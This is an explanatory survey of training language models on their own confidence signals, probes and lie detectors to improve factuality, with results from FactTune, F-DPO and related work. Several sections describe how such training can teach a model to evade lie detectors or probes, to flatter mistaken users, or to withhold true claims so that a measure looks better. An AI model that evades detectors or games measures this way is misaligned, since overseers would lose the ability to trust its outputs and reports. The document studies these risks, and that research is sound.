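# Training language models on their own confidence and truth signals

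## What a model's internal signals are and how training can use them

A language model writes text by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities. Its answers to factual questions are fluent whether or not they are true, but the computation behind an answer carries some information about whether that answer is right. Researchers can measure how often a model repeats an answer when asked again, how much probability it gives that answer, and what patterns appear in its activations, the numbers its layers compute while it reads or writes text. These measures are all called *internal signals*. Researchers traditionally used them to score finished answers, but *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift toward using them to steer a model's behavior. One way to do that is to turn the signals into training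 labels or rewards. A model trained this way might learn to state only what its signals support, or it might keep producing falsehoods that the signals no longer reveal.

### Three readings of one answer

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) uses the example question "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" The correct answer is Paris.

One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and see how much its answers agree. Tian and colleagues draw 20 answers, group those that mean the same thing, and use the largest group's share as the confidence. If 14 of the 20 name Paris, the confidence is 0.7. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) points out that this value describes the question, not any single response. The method also takes about ten times as much computation as less compute-intensive signals.

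Token probabilities give another reading of the model's confidence with almost no extra computation. Just before answering, the model might put 0.6 on "Paris" and 0.2 on "He", the start of a sentence that also ends in Paris. The probability of "Paris" alone can therefore understate the model's confidence in that answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic worked around this by showing the model its own proposed answer and asking whether it was true or false. They then read the probability of the option "True", which they named P(True).

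The last reading needs a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built a very simple one. They gave a model thousands of trivia questions, recorded one layer's activations at the last token of each question, and noted which questions the model then answered correctly. Averaging the activations for the two groups gives two points, $\mu_{\text{true}}$ and $\mu_{\text{false}}$, and the line between them is the direction $w=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}$. For a new question with activations $h$, the score is

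$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. A high score means that the activations resemble those that came before correct answers. It is not a probability, and it exists before the model has written a word of its reply.

These readings are only indirect evidence of whether an answer is true. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it 20 times out of 20, with a high token probability each time. A probe learns whatever happened to separate right from wrong in its training examples. Mistral 7B gave the writer A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892, ten years too late, and the probe's score for that question was among the highest for any wrong answer. Probes can also learn to solve the task themselves. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes recovered the correct result of sums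 that the model got wrong, and the evidence did not show whether they read the result from the model or had learned to do the sum.

A lie detector is a probe or other classifier trained to flag deceptive responses rather than wrong ones. The experiments in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) count a response as deceptive if it contradicts information earlier in the conversation. If a model gets Milne's birth year wrong by mistake, a good lie detector might rightly not flag the answer.

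### How well the signals track correctness

Researchers judge a confidence signal on two properties that are easy to confuse, calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Researchers usually measure this with expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. A model that is right on 28% of questions and reports 28% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

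Using a detector also requires choosing a threshold score above which a response is flagged. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of deceptive responses that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest responses that it wrongly flags. If 100 of 1,000 responses are deceptive, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% flags 90 deceptive responses and 9 honest ones. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. When Cundy and Gleave raised the permitted FPR of their detector from 0 to 25%, its TPR rose from about 35% to 99.8%.

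Kadavath and colleagues (2022) provided the best-known early evidence that confidence tracks correctness. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. On open questions, its answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall. The researchers also trained the model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. After training on trivia, the model predicted this with an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.624 on grade-school math problems. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, and P(True) stayed near 50% unless the prompt included worked examples.

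In a much larger test from Apple, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 650 experiments on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with confidence measured by the agreement among 50 sampled answers. Base models, which have only been pre-trained on large amounts of text, were well calibrated in nearly every test where they answered directly, and small ones did about as well as large ones. The paper proposes that this calibration results from minimizing the training loss. If a model were 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60%, shifting some probability away from its favorite answers would lower its loss, and pre-training should already have made such an easy improvement. This argument holds only if the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing. It tends to be unable to do so when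 it reasons step by step, and calibration on math problems did break down in that case.

Calibration also got worse after further training. Many assistant models were overconfident. In one family descended from Mistral 7B, the version trained on preferences was clearly miscalibrated, while the base model and a version trained only to imitate good answers were better calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same effect in an early assistant model, and flattening its output probabilities by a fixed amount largely corrected it. This complicates training on a confidence signal, because the training may damage the calibration that made the signal useful.

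Probes are unreliable on some tasks. For Llama 3.3 70B, the probe built by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.826 on trivia and 0.880 on naming a city's country, but only 0.499 on grade-school math, which is no better than guessing. Probes also do worse when a model reasons at length. In one comparison in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe on a 20-billion-parameter model at high reasoning effort scored 0.64, while a nonlinear one scored 0.76.

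The signals also don't agree well enough to substitute for one another. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared sample agreement, a probe and the model's stated confidence on 842 questions put to small Qwen2.5 models. Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error, 0.037 against 0.070 for agreement, but this was because it stayed close to the average accuracy. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well as stated confidence on the paper's measure, with the probe in between. The probe had been trained to predict disagreement among samples, not correctness, so the comparison may understate how well probes can perform. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found a probe generally best for two of three models and stated confidence best for the other. Developers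 probably have to choose a signal separately for each model and task.

### Why a model states what its signals do not support

A model's wording mostly does not reflect the information these signals carry. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and the presence of a hedge separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

Part of the reason is that pre-training rewards a model for predicting text. Tian and colleagues imagine a model that always replies "idk, probably Paris?" to the question about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace. It would nearly always be right, but its loss would be high whenever the training text contained any other reply. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and cities, including wrong ones, gets a lower loss. Each reply sampled from that model reads like a plain statement of fact, even when it names the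 wrong city. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a related case. A model should learn about a misconception that half the population holds, but it should not assert that misconception in half of its answers.

Later training on human preferences is meant to correct this but does so only in part. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose between a well-written response that agreed with a user's mistaken belief and one that corrected it and explained why. The workers, who had no fact-checking tools, tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions grew harder. A preference model is a program trained to predict such choices. The one behind the assistant Claude 2 scored the false response above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time, and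 above an explained correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that raters who cannot check the content may fall back on shortcuts such as length.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reexamined three preference datasets and found that preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average, often in cases where agreement was appropriate. Preference data does not teach flattery uniformly, but raters can still prefer a confident falsehood when they cannot tell that it is false. An internal signal might supply some of the information they lack.

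### How training on preferences works

Most of the methods that use internal signals borrow the machinery of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model in training, the policy $\pi_\theta$, receives a prompt $x$ and produces a response $y$. A reward function $r(x,y)$ gives the response a score. Rafailov and colleagues write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

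The first term is the average reward over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The second is the KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the output probabilities of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best possible policy under this objective is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

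where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. So each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against another by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. With a small $\beta$, a response that the reference model almost never gives can come to dominate if it scores slightly better, whether or not it deserves to.

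The rewards themselves usually come from comparisons, since people find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to grade one. The Bradley-Terry formula links the two:

$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)}+e^{r(x,b)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big).$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers response $a$ to response $b$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the rater is equally likely to prefer either response, and if they differ by one point, the rater has a 73% chance of preferring the higher-reward response.

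Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward function. Solving the formula for the best policy gives the reward as $\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. What remains is a loss that trains the policy directly on pairs:

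$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \Delta_i=\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of prompts with response pairs, $y_w$ is the preferred response, and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ measure, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely each response is under the policy than under the reference model. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the updates are strongest on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. The formula has no term for truth, so if the labels favor confident falsehoods, DPO trains the policy toward them.

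GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that trains the policy on responses it has just written. For each prompt, the policy writes several responses and a reward function scores them. The update makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. The KL penalty still applies. The updated policy then writes new responses for the next update.

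When training uses a lie detector, it matters a great deal whether the model learns from fixed responses (off-policy training, as in DPO) or from its own new ones (on-policy training, as in GRPO). DPO's pairs may well come from the same model, but they are generated before training and do not change. GRPO scores new responses from the policy as it trains, so a response rewarded for a bad reason can become more common as soon as it appears. Cundy and Gleave suggest that a policy limited to one fixed pair per prompt has more difficulty learning which features of a response get it past a detector.

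### Where a signal can enter training

The least direct use of a signal is to rank pairs of responses. In factuality tuning, Tian and colleagues label the response the model is more confident about as preferred, then run DPO on the pairs. A signal can also determine who reviews a response. In the lie-detector labelling that Cundy and Gleave study, flagged responses go to a careful and expensive reviewer, while unflagged ones stay with cheaper raters whom a lie can fool. More directly, the signal can be all or part of the reward, so that every new response gets a score from the detector or from the model's own confidence. The most direct method makes the detector's score part of the loss and passes gradients through the detector, so training calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that score.

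Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, covers the last two routes in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He adds two variations: altering a model's activations during training and retraining the probe at regular intervals.

What training can exploit depends on how directly the detector's score affects the weight updates. With gradients, every update has a direction that lowers the score, and some of those directions change the activations while barely changing the text. A reward provides less information, so the policy has to happen upon a response that scores well before training can reinforce it, although GRPO gives it many attempts. With fixed pairs, the detector runs once, before training, and the policy can learn only from patterns in the resulting labels. It also matters which model's activations the detector reads. Cundy and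 Gleave apply their detector to the original model, so the policy can influence the score only through the text it writes, not by changing its own activations.

It is uncertain how much safer it is to use a probe in the reward than to pass gradients through it. Nanda guesses that using it in the reward is less worrying, and that regularly retraining the probe is more worrying because it would make the model hard to probe at all. A commenter on his essay guessed that rewards are the riskier method, because gradients would mostly disable the one probe in use, while reinforcement learning might teach a model to evade other probes as well.

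### What training can produce

Suppose a model writes a biography with ten claims, three of them false, and its internal signals are weak for those three. Training on the signals could lead to honest reporting, in which the model states what its internal signals support and says so when they are weak. In this example, it would keep the seven true claims and mark the other three as uncertain. An honest report can still be false if the model is confidently mistaken. Training could also lead to withholding, in which the model avoids errors by making fewer or vaguer claims, or by declining to answer. If it wrote only four safe claims, the biography would have no errors but would omit three true facts. Training could also lead to undetected deception, which is false or misleading output that the detector does not flag. Some papers call producing such output "evasion". This risk is an example of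 Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

The detector raises fewer alarms in all of these outcomes, so its alarms cannot distinguish them. A lower error rate is evidence against undetected deception, but it is consistent with both withholding and honest reporting. To tell the outcomes apart, researchers need to check the facts independently of the detector and count how many true claims the model still makes.

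## Preference tuning on the model's own confidence

Much of the work on training with internal signals builds on factuality tuning, which Tian and colleagues introduced in 2023, partly to avoid the cost of human fact-checking. Professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes to check one generated biography, and annotating 505 biographies cost about $2,000. A model's confidence takes only computation to measure, so Tian and colleagues tested how well it could replace a fact-checker.

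FactTune-MC ("model confidence") ranks responses by how confident a model is about the facts in them, while FactTune-FS ranks them with FactScore, an automated fact-checker that compares each claim with a Wikipedia article. The two versions are otherwise trained the same way, so the difference in their factual accuracy shows how much a developer loses by replacing an outside reference with a model's confidence.

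### From sampled biographies to preference pairs

Both versions start by sampling several responses to one prompt, such as a request for a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, splits each response into atomic claims, statements that contain a single fact. For FactTune-MC, it then turns each claim into a question, which needs to be unambiguous. For example, "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" should become "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" If the question were only "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", a model might answer "basketball" half the time, and its confidence would look low because the question was ambiguous, even if the model knew which instrument he plays.

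Each claim's score is the agreement among 20 sampled answers to its question. A simple rule groups answers that contain the same words, ignoring common ones such as "the". The average over all claims is the score for the response:

$$s(y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\,p_{ij}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of claims in response $y$, and $p_{ij}$ is the share of the 20 answers to question $i$ that fall into group $j$. DPO then trains on every pair of responses to the same prompt, with the higher-scoring one as the preferred response.

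The table below works through two short biographies of Wollstonecraft, with invented numbers.

| Question | Biography A | Biography B | Largest group of 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what year was she born? | 1759 | 1757 (wrong) | 16 answers, "1759": 0.80 |
| What is her best-known book? | *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* | the same | 19 answers: 0.95 |
| Whom did she marry? | William Godwin | William Godwin | 18 answers: 0.90 |
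| Where did she open a school? | Newington Green | (no claim) | 7 answers, "Newington Green": 0.35 |
| Which famous novel did her daughter write? | (no claim) | *Frankenstein* | 19 answers: 0.95 |

Biography A scores (0.80 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.35) / 4 = 0.75, and biography B scores (0.80 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.90. FactTune-MC would label B as preferred, although B has the wrong birth year and A has no errors. FactScore would rank A higher, since Wikipedia supports all four of its claims and only three of B's.

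The training data covered 296 well-known people, with 10 biographies each. That makes 45 pairs per person and at most 13,320 in total, less any ties. A second dataset covered 150 medical conditions, with six questions about each and six answers to each question, which makes at most 13,500 pairs. Tian and colleagues trained two open 7-billion-parameter models from Meta, Llama-1 and Llama-2, and tested them on 59 other people and 50 other conditions. They took all the training responses and confidence samples from Llama-1, so Llama-2 was trained on Llama-1's confidence rather than its own.

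### Results for the two versions

The simplest baseline was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model only to imitate the sampled responses. Tian and colleagues also tested Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences, and two methods applied while a model generates text. Inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts activations in a direction associated with true claims, and DOLA contrasts the predictions of different layers. Each table cell gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per response.

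| Method | Llama-1, biographies | Llama-1, medical | Llama-2, biographies | Llama-2, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.78 / 12.16 | 10.75 / 6.31 | 12.19 / 5.19 | 11.75 / 6.75 |
| ITI | 11.67 / 6.69 | 8.91 / 5.16 | 18.50 / 5.75 | 10.97 / 4.06 |
| DOLA | 11.75 / 3.84 | 8.03 / 5.91 | 13.41 / 5.84 | 9.72 / 4.38 |
| Llama-2-Chat | – | – | 19.03 / 6.41 | 9.63 / 5.50 |
| FactTune-FS | 14.81 / 3.75 | 10.88 / 4.50 | 17.06 / 2.00 | 12.53 / 3.47 |
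| FactTune-MC | 10.59 / 2.94 | 12.31 / 6.88 | 11.31 / 2.06 | 11.41 / 4.80 |

Compared with SFT, FactTune-FS made more correct claims and fewer errors in every column. FactTune-MC made fewer errors in three of the four.

The paper's best-known result is that FactTune-FS on Llama-2 reduced the error rate by 58% for biographies and 40% for medical questions, compared with Llama-2-Chat. By the same calculation, FactTune-MC reduced it by 39% and 19%. In 2024 Tian and colleagues published a conference version with slightly fewer people in the training set (288) and larger test sets. Its abstract gives reductions of 53% for biographies and 50% for medical questions, but the figures in its results table work out to 47% and 50% for FactTune-FS, and only 4% and 23% for FactTune-MC.

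FactScore also graded the models, which favors the version trained on it. As a check, Tian and colleagues asked people to grade 25 responses from each Llama-1 model. The graders put accuracy on biographies at 58% for SFT and 85% for FactTune-FS, so the gain seems to be real. The graders did not assess FactTune-MC, but its training never used FactScore, so it had less opportunity to exploit the measure.

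### What the score measures

The example shows a weakness in the confidence score, which depends on the questions a response raises but not on the answers it gives. Both biographies raise the question of Wollstonecraft's birth year, and both receive 0.80 for it, whichever year they give. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) write in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* that the method "disregards the claims entirely".

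Tian and colleagues largely intended this. In the conference version, they describe their goal as encouraging responses that raise questions the model is likely to answer correctly. The approach makes sense if the claims and the sampled answers come from the same model. When 95% of the sampled answers agree, the biography probably contains that answer too, and a well-calibrated model is probably right. The score is then a reasonable forecast of an average biography's accuracy. But it cannot distinguish an accurate biography from an inaccurate one on the same topics, so it can teach a model to choose familiar subjects without teaching it to correct its errors.

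Tian and colleagues tested several ways of scoring, but none removes this weakness. The 2023 version of the paper tested entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread. The conference version tested "expected confidence", the sum of the squared shares, $\sum_j p_j^2$. If a model gives 1955 as Yo-Yo Ma's birth year 70% of the time and 1953 the rest of the time, its expected confidence is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. That is the chance that a calibrated model gets the year right when it samples an answer from its own distribution. A biography that says 1955 and one that says 1953 still get the same score. Expected confidence and the largest share performed similarly. On Llama-1 biographies, the largest share led to 9.74 correct claims and 2.42 errors, and expected confidence led to 10.84 and 3.28.

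The missing comparison is with a score that rates each claim by the share of answers that agree with it. If 2 of the 20 answers gave 1757 as Wollstonecraft's birth year, biography B's wrong date would score 0.10 instead of 0.80. Its average would drop to 0.725, and biography A would have the higher average.

The published samples suggest that FactTune-MC sometimes corrected errors. In a biography of the Indian businessman Mukesh Ambani, the SFT model gave his birthplace as Mumbai, while FactTune-MC correctly gave Aden, though one sample could easily be luck. Another FactTune-MC biography dated Greta Gerwig's film *Lady Bird* to 2012, five years too early, and stated this as flatly as its other claims. The preference pairs don't specifically reward a model for marking a claim as uncertain, so the training is unlikely to produce fully honest reporting.

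### Errors avoided and facts lost

Counting correct claims tests whether a model is withholding them. In the 2023 version, Tian and colleagues plotted the numbers of correct and incorrect claims and marked the region where a model makes more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones than SFT. FactTune-FS was inside this region and FactTune-MC was just outside. The next table shows how FactTune-MC changed the two counts relative to SFT in each version of the paper.

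| Setting | 2023: correct | 2023: incorrect | 2024: correct | 2024: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | −3.19 | −9.22 | −3.80 | −4.12 |
| Llama-2, biographies | −0.88 | −3.13 | −1.73 | −2.98 |
| Llama-1, medical | +1.56 | +0.57 | +1.55 | −1.30 |
| Llama-2, medical | −0.34 | −1.95 | +2.26 | −0.96 |

On biographies, FactTune-MC reduced the number of correct claims every time. The loss looks small for Llama-1 in the 2023 version, but the SFT baseline in that version was unusually poor, with 12.16 errors per biography against 6.54 in the later one. With the better baseline, the model lost almost one correct claim for every error it avoided. It was still selective in what it left out, since correct claims fell by 28% and errors by 63%, whereas dropping claims at random would have reduced both by the same proportion.

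Medical answers in the conference version improved on both counts. One possible reason is that a question about the symptoms of a stroke leaves less room to choose what to mention than a biography does. Tian and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Averaging also encourages the model to withhold claims, because deleting any claim with below-average confidence raises the score, even if the claim is true. Without the true sentence about her school, biography A's score would rise from 0.75 to 0.88. FactScore also takes an average, but over right and wrong verdicts, so deleting a true claim lowers the score if the response contains errors and leaves it unchanged otherwise. FactTune-FS therefore gave the model no comparable incentive to drop true claims it was unsure about.

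### Scoring the claim itself

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, removed the mismatch between claim and score by measuring the model's P(True) for each claim itself, so a wrong birth year could score lower than a right one. They also used GPT-3.5 to extract the claims and write questions. They averaged P(True) over the claims in each response, ranked the responses by that average and ran DPO.

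On its own, this change did little to improve accuracy. For Llama-1, correct claims per biography fell 19%, from 7.70 to 6.21, and errors fell 22%, from 16.92 to 13.19, which is close to what writing a fifth less would produce. The model's judgments of its claims were probably too poor to help it choose between them. With Llama-2, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.80 on commonsense questions but only 0.51 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, and 0.53 on medical exam questions.

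Zhang and colleagues then trained the evaluator by collecting the model's answers to about 82,000 questions, marking them against known correct answers, and teaching the model to predict the marks. With this better signal, Llama-1 made 8.54 correct claims and 13.49 errors per biography, an improvement on both counts. Llama-2 made more correct claims (12.12, up from 8.84) but also more errors (14.44, up from 12.65). The ranking still used only the model's own judgment, but the known correct answers had shaped that judgment during training.

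Zhang and colleagues also reran FactTune-MC and got the opposite result to the original. Llama-2's correct claims rose from 8.84 to 12.64, and its errors rose from 12.65 to 16.16. They suggest that their small number of training prompts may explain the discrepancy. Either way, training on this kind of confidence score does not reliably make a model say less.

Chen and colleagues scored claims by agreement instead. They sampled 30 responses to each prompt, treated every sentence as a claim, and grouped sentences with similar meanings across the responses. A response gained a point for each sentence whose group had at least two members and lost a point for each of its other sentences. They then used DPO to train the model on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for each prompt. The method needs neither GPT-3.5 nor outside labels. Because points are summed, not averaged, a long response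 can score highest if its sentences recur elsewhere.

Training made Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, slightly more accurate on biographies (from 55.9% to 58.0%), and it made more claims (68 per response, up from 61). Phi-3 Mini, a smaller Microsoft model, improved from 41.7% to 51.8% but made fewer claims (67, down from 88). Multiplying these averages suggests that Phi-3 lost about two correct claims per biography and avoided about 19 errors, a much better tradeoff than FactTune-MC's. Phi-3's samples agreed with one another less often, so its longer responses tended to receive more penalties, and training favored shorter ones.

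Chen and colleagues also checked whether brevity alone could explain the gain. When they always preferred the shortest response, Phi-3 made only 10.6 claims per biography, and 42.8% of them were correct, barely better than before training. The gain therefore came from which claims the model dropped or changed. A second round of training on the model's new responses raised its consistency score from 1.27 to 2.30, but accuracy fell from 51.8% to 48.2%. They attribute the drop to overfitting to the training topics. The mismatch between consistency and accuracy is mild here, but it can become much more severe when confidence is the only reward.

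### Training on facts the model already knows

One advantage of these methods comes from the source of their responses. In 2024, Lin, Gao and colleagues showed in *FLAME* that training on more accurate text can make a model less accurate. When they gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 access to retrieved documents, the number of correct claims in its biographies rose from 14.4 to 18.6, and the number of errors fell from 22.0 to 15.9. They then trained the same model on these biographies, without giving it the documents.

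After imitating the document-assisted biographies, the model made 23.7 errors per response, against 21.8 for a model that had imitated unassisted ones. When Lin and colleagues used DPO with the assisted biographies as preferred and the unassisted ones as rejected, errors rose to 34.9 and correct claims fell to 12.7. When both responses in a pair came from the unassisted model and FactScore chose between them, the trained model made 15.4 correct claims and 20.7 errors. Their explanation for the extra errors is that the assisted text contained facts the model didn't know, so training taught it to assert things without knowing them.

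This supports drawing preference pairs from the model's own responses, as Tian and colleagues did for Llama-1, but it doesn't show that the model's confidence should be used to rank them. In the full FLAME method, a separate system checks claims against retrieved documents. Lin and colleagues used the method to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 on general instructions, combining the factuality pairs with ordinary pairs that rewarded following instructions. Compared with standard training, FLAME raised the number of correct claims per biography from 24.6 to 25.9 and reduced errors from 35.0 to 28.5, with no loss in instruction following.

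Training the standard fine-tuned model on factuality pairs alone lowered errors from 26.8 to 23.9, but it also lowered correct claims from 21.1 to 19.8. The resulting model won only 41% of head-to-head comparisons on general instructions against the model trained to follow instructions. Even the combined training made the model withhold some information, though perhaps desirably. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, a FLAME model gave a fairly short reply, while the standard model gave a detailed one full of errors.

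### Rewarding coverage as well as accuracy

Later work tries to address the loss of correct claims directly in the training objective. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of the problem in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from the Chinese company Baidu. They tuned Qwen2.5-14B on its own P(True) and tested it on LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. Precision, the share of claims that were correct, rose from 0.685 to 0.718. Recall, which measures how much correct information the answers contain, fell from 0.614 to 0.232.

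Their own method adds a reward for completeness. For each training question, they sampled eight answers from the base model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and turned the supported ones into a checklist. They also trained a small reward model to predict which of the base model's claims were true. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then rewarded the policy for covering the checklist and making claims the reward model rated as true. On LongFact, recall rose to 0.776 and precision to 0.704.

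Li and colleagues then varied the weight on each reward, which showed a tradeoff between precision and recall. On a set of Wikipedia-based questions, the base model had a recall of 0.661 and a precision of 0.435. With only the truthfulness reward, precision rose to 0.724 and recall fell to 0.369. With only the checklist, recall was 0.678 and precision fell slightly to 0.424. The chosen mixture reached a recall of 0.681 and a precision of 0.552. Both rewards depend on Wikipedia checks made before training, which itself involves no searches. Li and colleagues warn that treating the base model's knowledge as the limit could reinforce its mistakes, and they rely on these checks to reduce that risk.

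A reward can also put an explicit price on each claim. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model to attach a confidence to every claim, and then reward factual accuracy with

$$r(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{N}(z_k-\epsilon),$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if an outside fact-checker supports claim $k$ and 0 if not. In their main experiments $\epsilon$ is 0.6, so a correct claim earns 0.4 and an incorrect one costs 0.6. Adding a claim pays off on average only if it has more than a 60% chance of being correct. A developer who worries more about lost facts can lower $\epsilon$, and one who worries more about errors can raise it. With the whole method, accuracy on biographies rose from 45.7% to 65.9%. Liu and Wang report that recall stayed competitive with the base model's on a benchmark that measures it against reference lists of claims.

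The averages used in factuality tuning include no fixed penalty for each added claim. The number of claims a model learns to make therefore depends on how length and confidence correlate in the sampled responses, which helps explain why similar methods made some models write less and others more.

### Replacing confidence with factuality labels

F-DPO, which Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, introduced, drops the model's confidence altogether. It starts from an existing dataset of preference pairs and asks GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model, to label each response as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred response is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It also changes the DPO loss:

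$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l-\lambda d)\big)\Big].$$

F-DPO adds only the term $\lambda d$ to the ordinary DPO loss, where $d$ is 1 if only the preferred response is factual and 0 if the two labels match. In ordinary DPO, a pair's gradient weight falls below half its maximum as soon as $\Delta_w-\Delta_l$ passes zero. For pairs that differ in factuality, F-DPO moves that point to $\lambda$, which Chaduvula and colleagues set to 100, so these pairs keep a large gradient weight for much longer.

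The F-DPO experiments used seven open models and about 45,000 training pairs, including some with errors inserted on purpose. Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models, which fits the worry that preference data can favor confident falsehoods. F-DPO produced a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven. The rate for Qwen3-8B was 42.4% before training, 30.2% after DPO and 8.4% after F-DPO. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rates were 7.2%, 8.0% and 0.8%. F-DPO generally lowered the rate from its starting level, but it raised the smallest Gemma model's rate from 9.8% to 11.6%.

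Part of this success may reflect the choice of judge. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so a model could improve by learning which errors GPT-4o-mini misses, though its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.8 on a sample. A more basic problem is that Chaduvula and colleagues did not count correct claims. They measured the hallucination rate as the share of responses scoring below 5 out of 10, so a short, safe answer could score as well as a full one. They describe the trained model's responses on TruthfulQA as more cautious and concise, which could mean that the model has better judgment or that it withholds correct information.

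Unlike training on confidence alone, training on outside labels can correct errors that the model makes consistently. If a model repeats a misconception in all 20 samples, FactTune-MC gives the misconception a perfect score, and P(True) may do no better, as its near-random result on TruthfulQA suggests. A judge with the right answer can label the misconception as false. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, F-DPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

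Confidence-based training can work when there is no reliable reference or stronger judge, and it can draw its pairs from the model's own responses. F-DPO instead takes its responses from an existing dataset, which could contain facts the trained model doesn't know. The experiments by Lin and colleagues suggest that this could increase errors, but the lower hallucination rates in six of the seven models suggest that it doesn't have to. Counting correct and incorrect claims after F-DPO would help settle whether it does.

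## Using confidence as the only reward

FactTune-MC measures a model's confidence once, before training starts. Reinforcement learning can measure it again after every update and reward the model for being certain. Researchers have tried this mainly in mathematics and coding. The standard approach in those fields, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards a model for matching an answer key or passing tests. Answer keys are expensive, and problems that human experts can't solve may not have one. Measuring certainty takes little computation, but when certainty is the only reward, nothing in training checks whether an answer is right.

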